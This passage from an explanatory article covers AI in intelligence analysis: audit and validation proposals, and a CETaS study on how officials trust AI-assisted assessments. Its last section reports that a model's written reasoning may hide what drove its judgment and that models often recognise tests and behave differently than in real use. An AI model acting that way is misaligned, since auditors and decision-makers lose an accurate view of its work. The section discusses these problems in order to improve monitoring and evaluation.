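5. Keep audit logs, add validation steps, and review afterwards whether AI contributed to a mistaken judgment.

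The first and last proposals have the firmest basis, because investigators can examine only the prompts that someone kept. ICD 505 already requires some of these records. The West Point cadets' results also give tentative support to training. The second proposal would be stronger if it excluded techniques that have failed their tests, or required agencies to test them first. The third works only to the extent that the models make different errors, so the human judgment in it is more valuable than the extra models.

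### Telling the decision-maker

A careful analyst still has to explain to a minister what a model contributed. Hughes and colleagues, who work with the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute, studied how to do this. Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation, which produces assessments for the government, and GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency, commissioned the study. The researchers interviewed 30 people, mostly analysts and officials, and ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials used invented AI output to deal with a threat to an election.

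Officials' technical knowledge varied widely. They generally trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why. They were more willing to act on its output when ordinary sources supported it. Both preferences are consistent with the German experiment, in which the tool helped most with short factual answers.

Hughes and colleagues made six recommendations. The body that sets British analytic standards should provide standard wording for AI's limitations and decide when an assessment must mention AI. Assessments should stay readable for non-specialists, with technical details available on request. Analysts and decision-makers should both get training, and decision-makers should be able to get a short expert briefing just before a high-stakes meeting. A formal programme should accredit AI systems for intelligence work.

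The study recorded what officials said they would trust, but didn't test whether they could tell good output from bad. The exercise used a classification system rather than a language model, and the officials knew researchers were watching. One recommendation is to train decision-makers "to build their trust" in such assessments, which is the wrong aim if the assessments are unreliable. Training should instead help them trust a model about as much as its past accuracy justifies.

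The heads of GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Committee welcomed the study in its foreword but did not commit to any of its six recommendations. Hughes and colleagues argue that refusing to use AI has a downside, because British standards require comprehensive analysis and people cannot read everything.

### What an audit cannot see

The reasoning a model writes before judging an attack unlikely may leave out what drove that judgment, so an auditor who reads it may not learn why the model reached its answer. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected. An auditor can get firmer evidence by removing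 one report or phrase from the prompt and running it again many times, although this shows only what changed the answer.

Models also often identify a task as a possible test, and they may then behave differently than in real use. For example, a test with an invented country and an unusually neat dilemma may produce a more careful answer than a real cable would. Agencies can make their tests less obvious by using old reports whose outcomes they know, provided that the model has not already learned those outcomes in training. They can also check a random sample of the model's everyday work, which avoids the need for a realistic test but takes experienced analysts' time.
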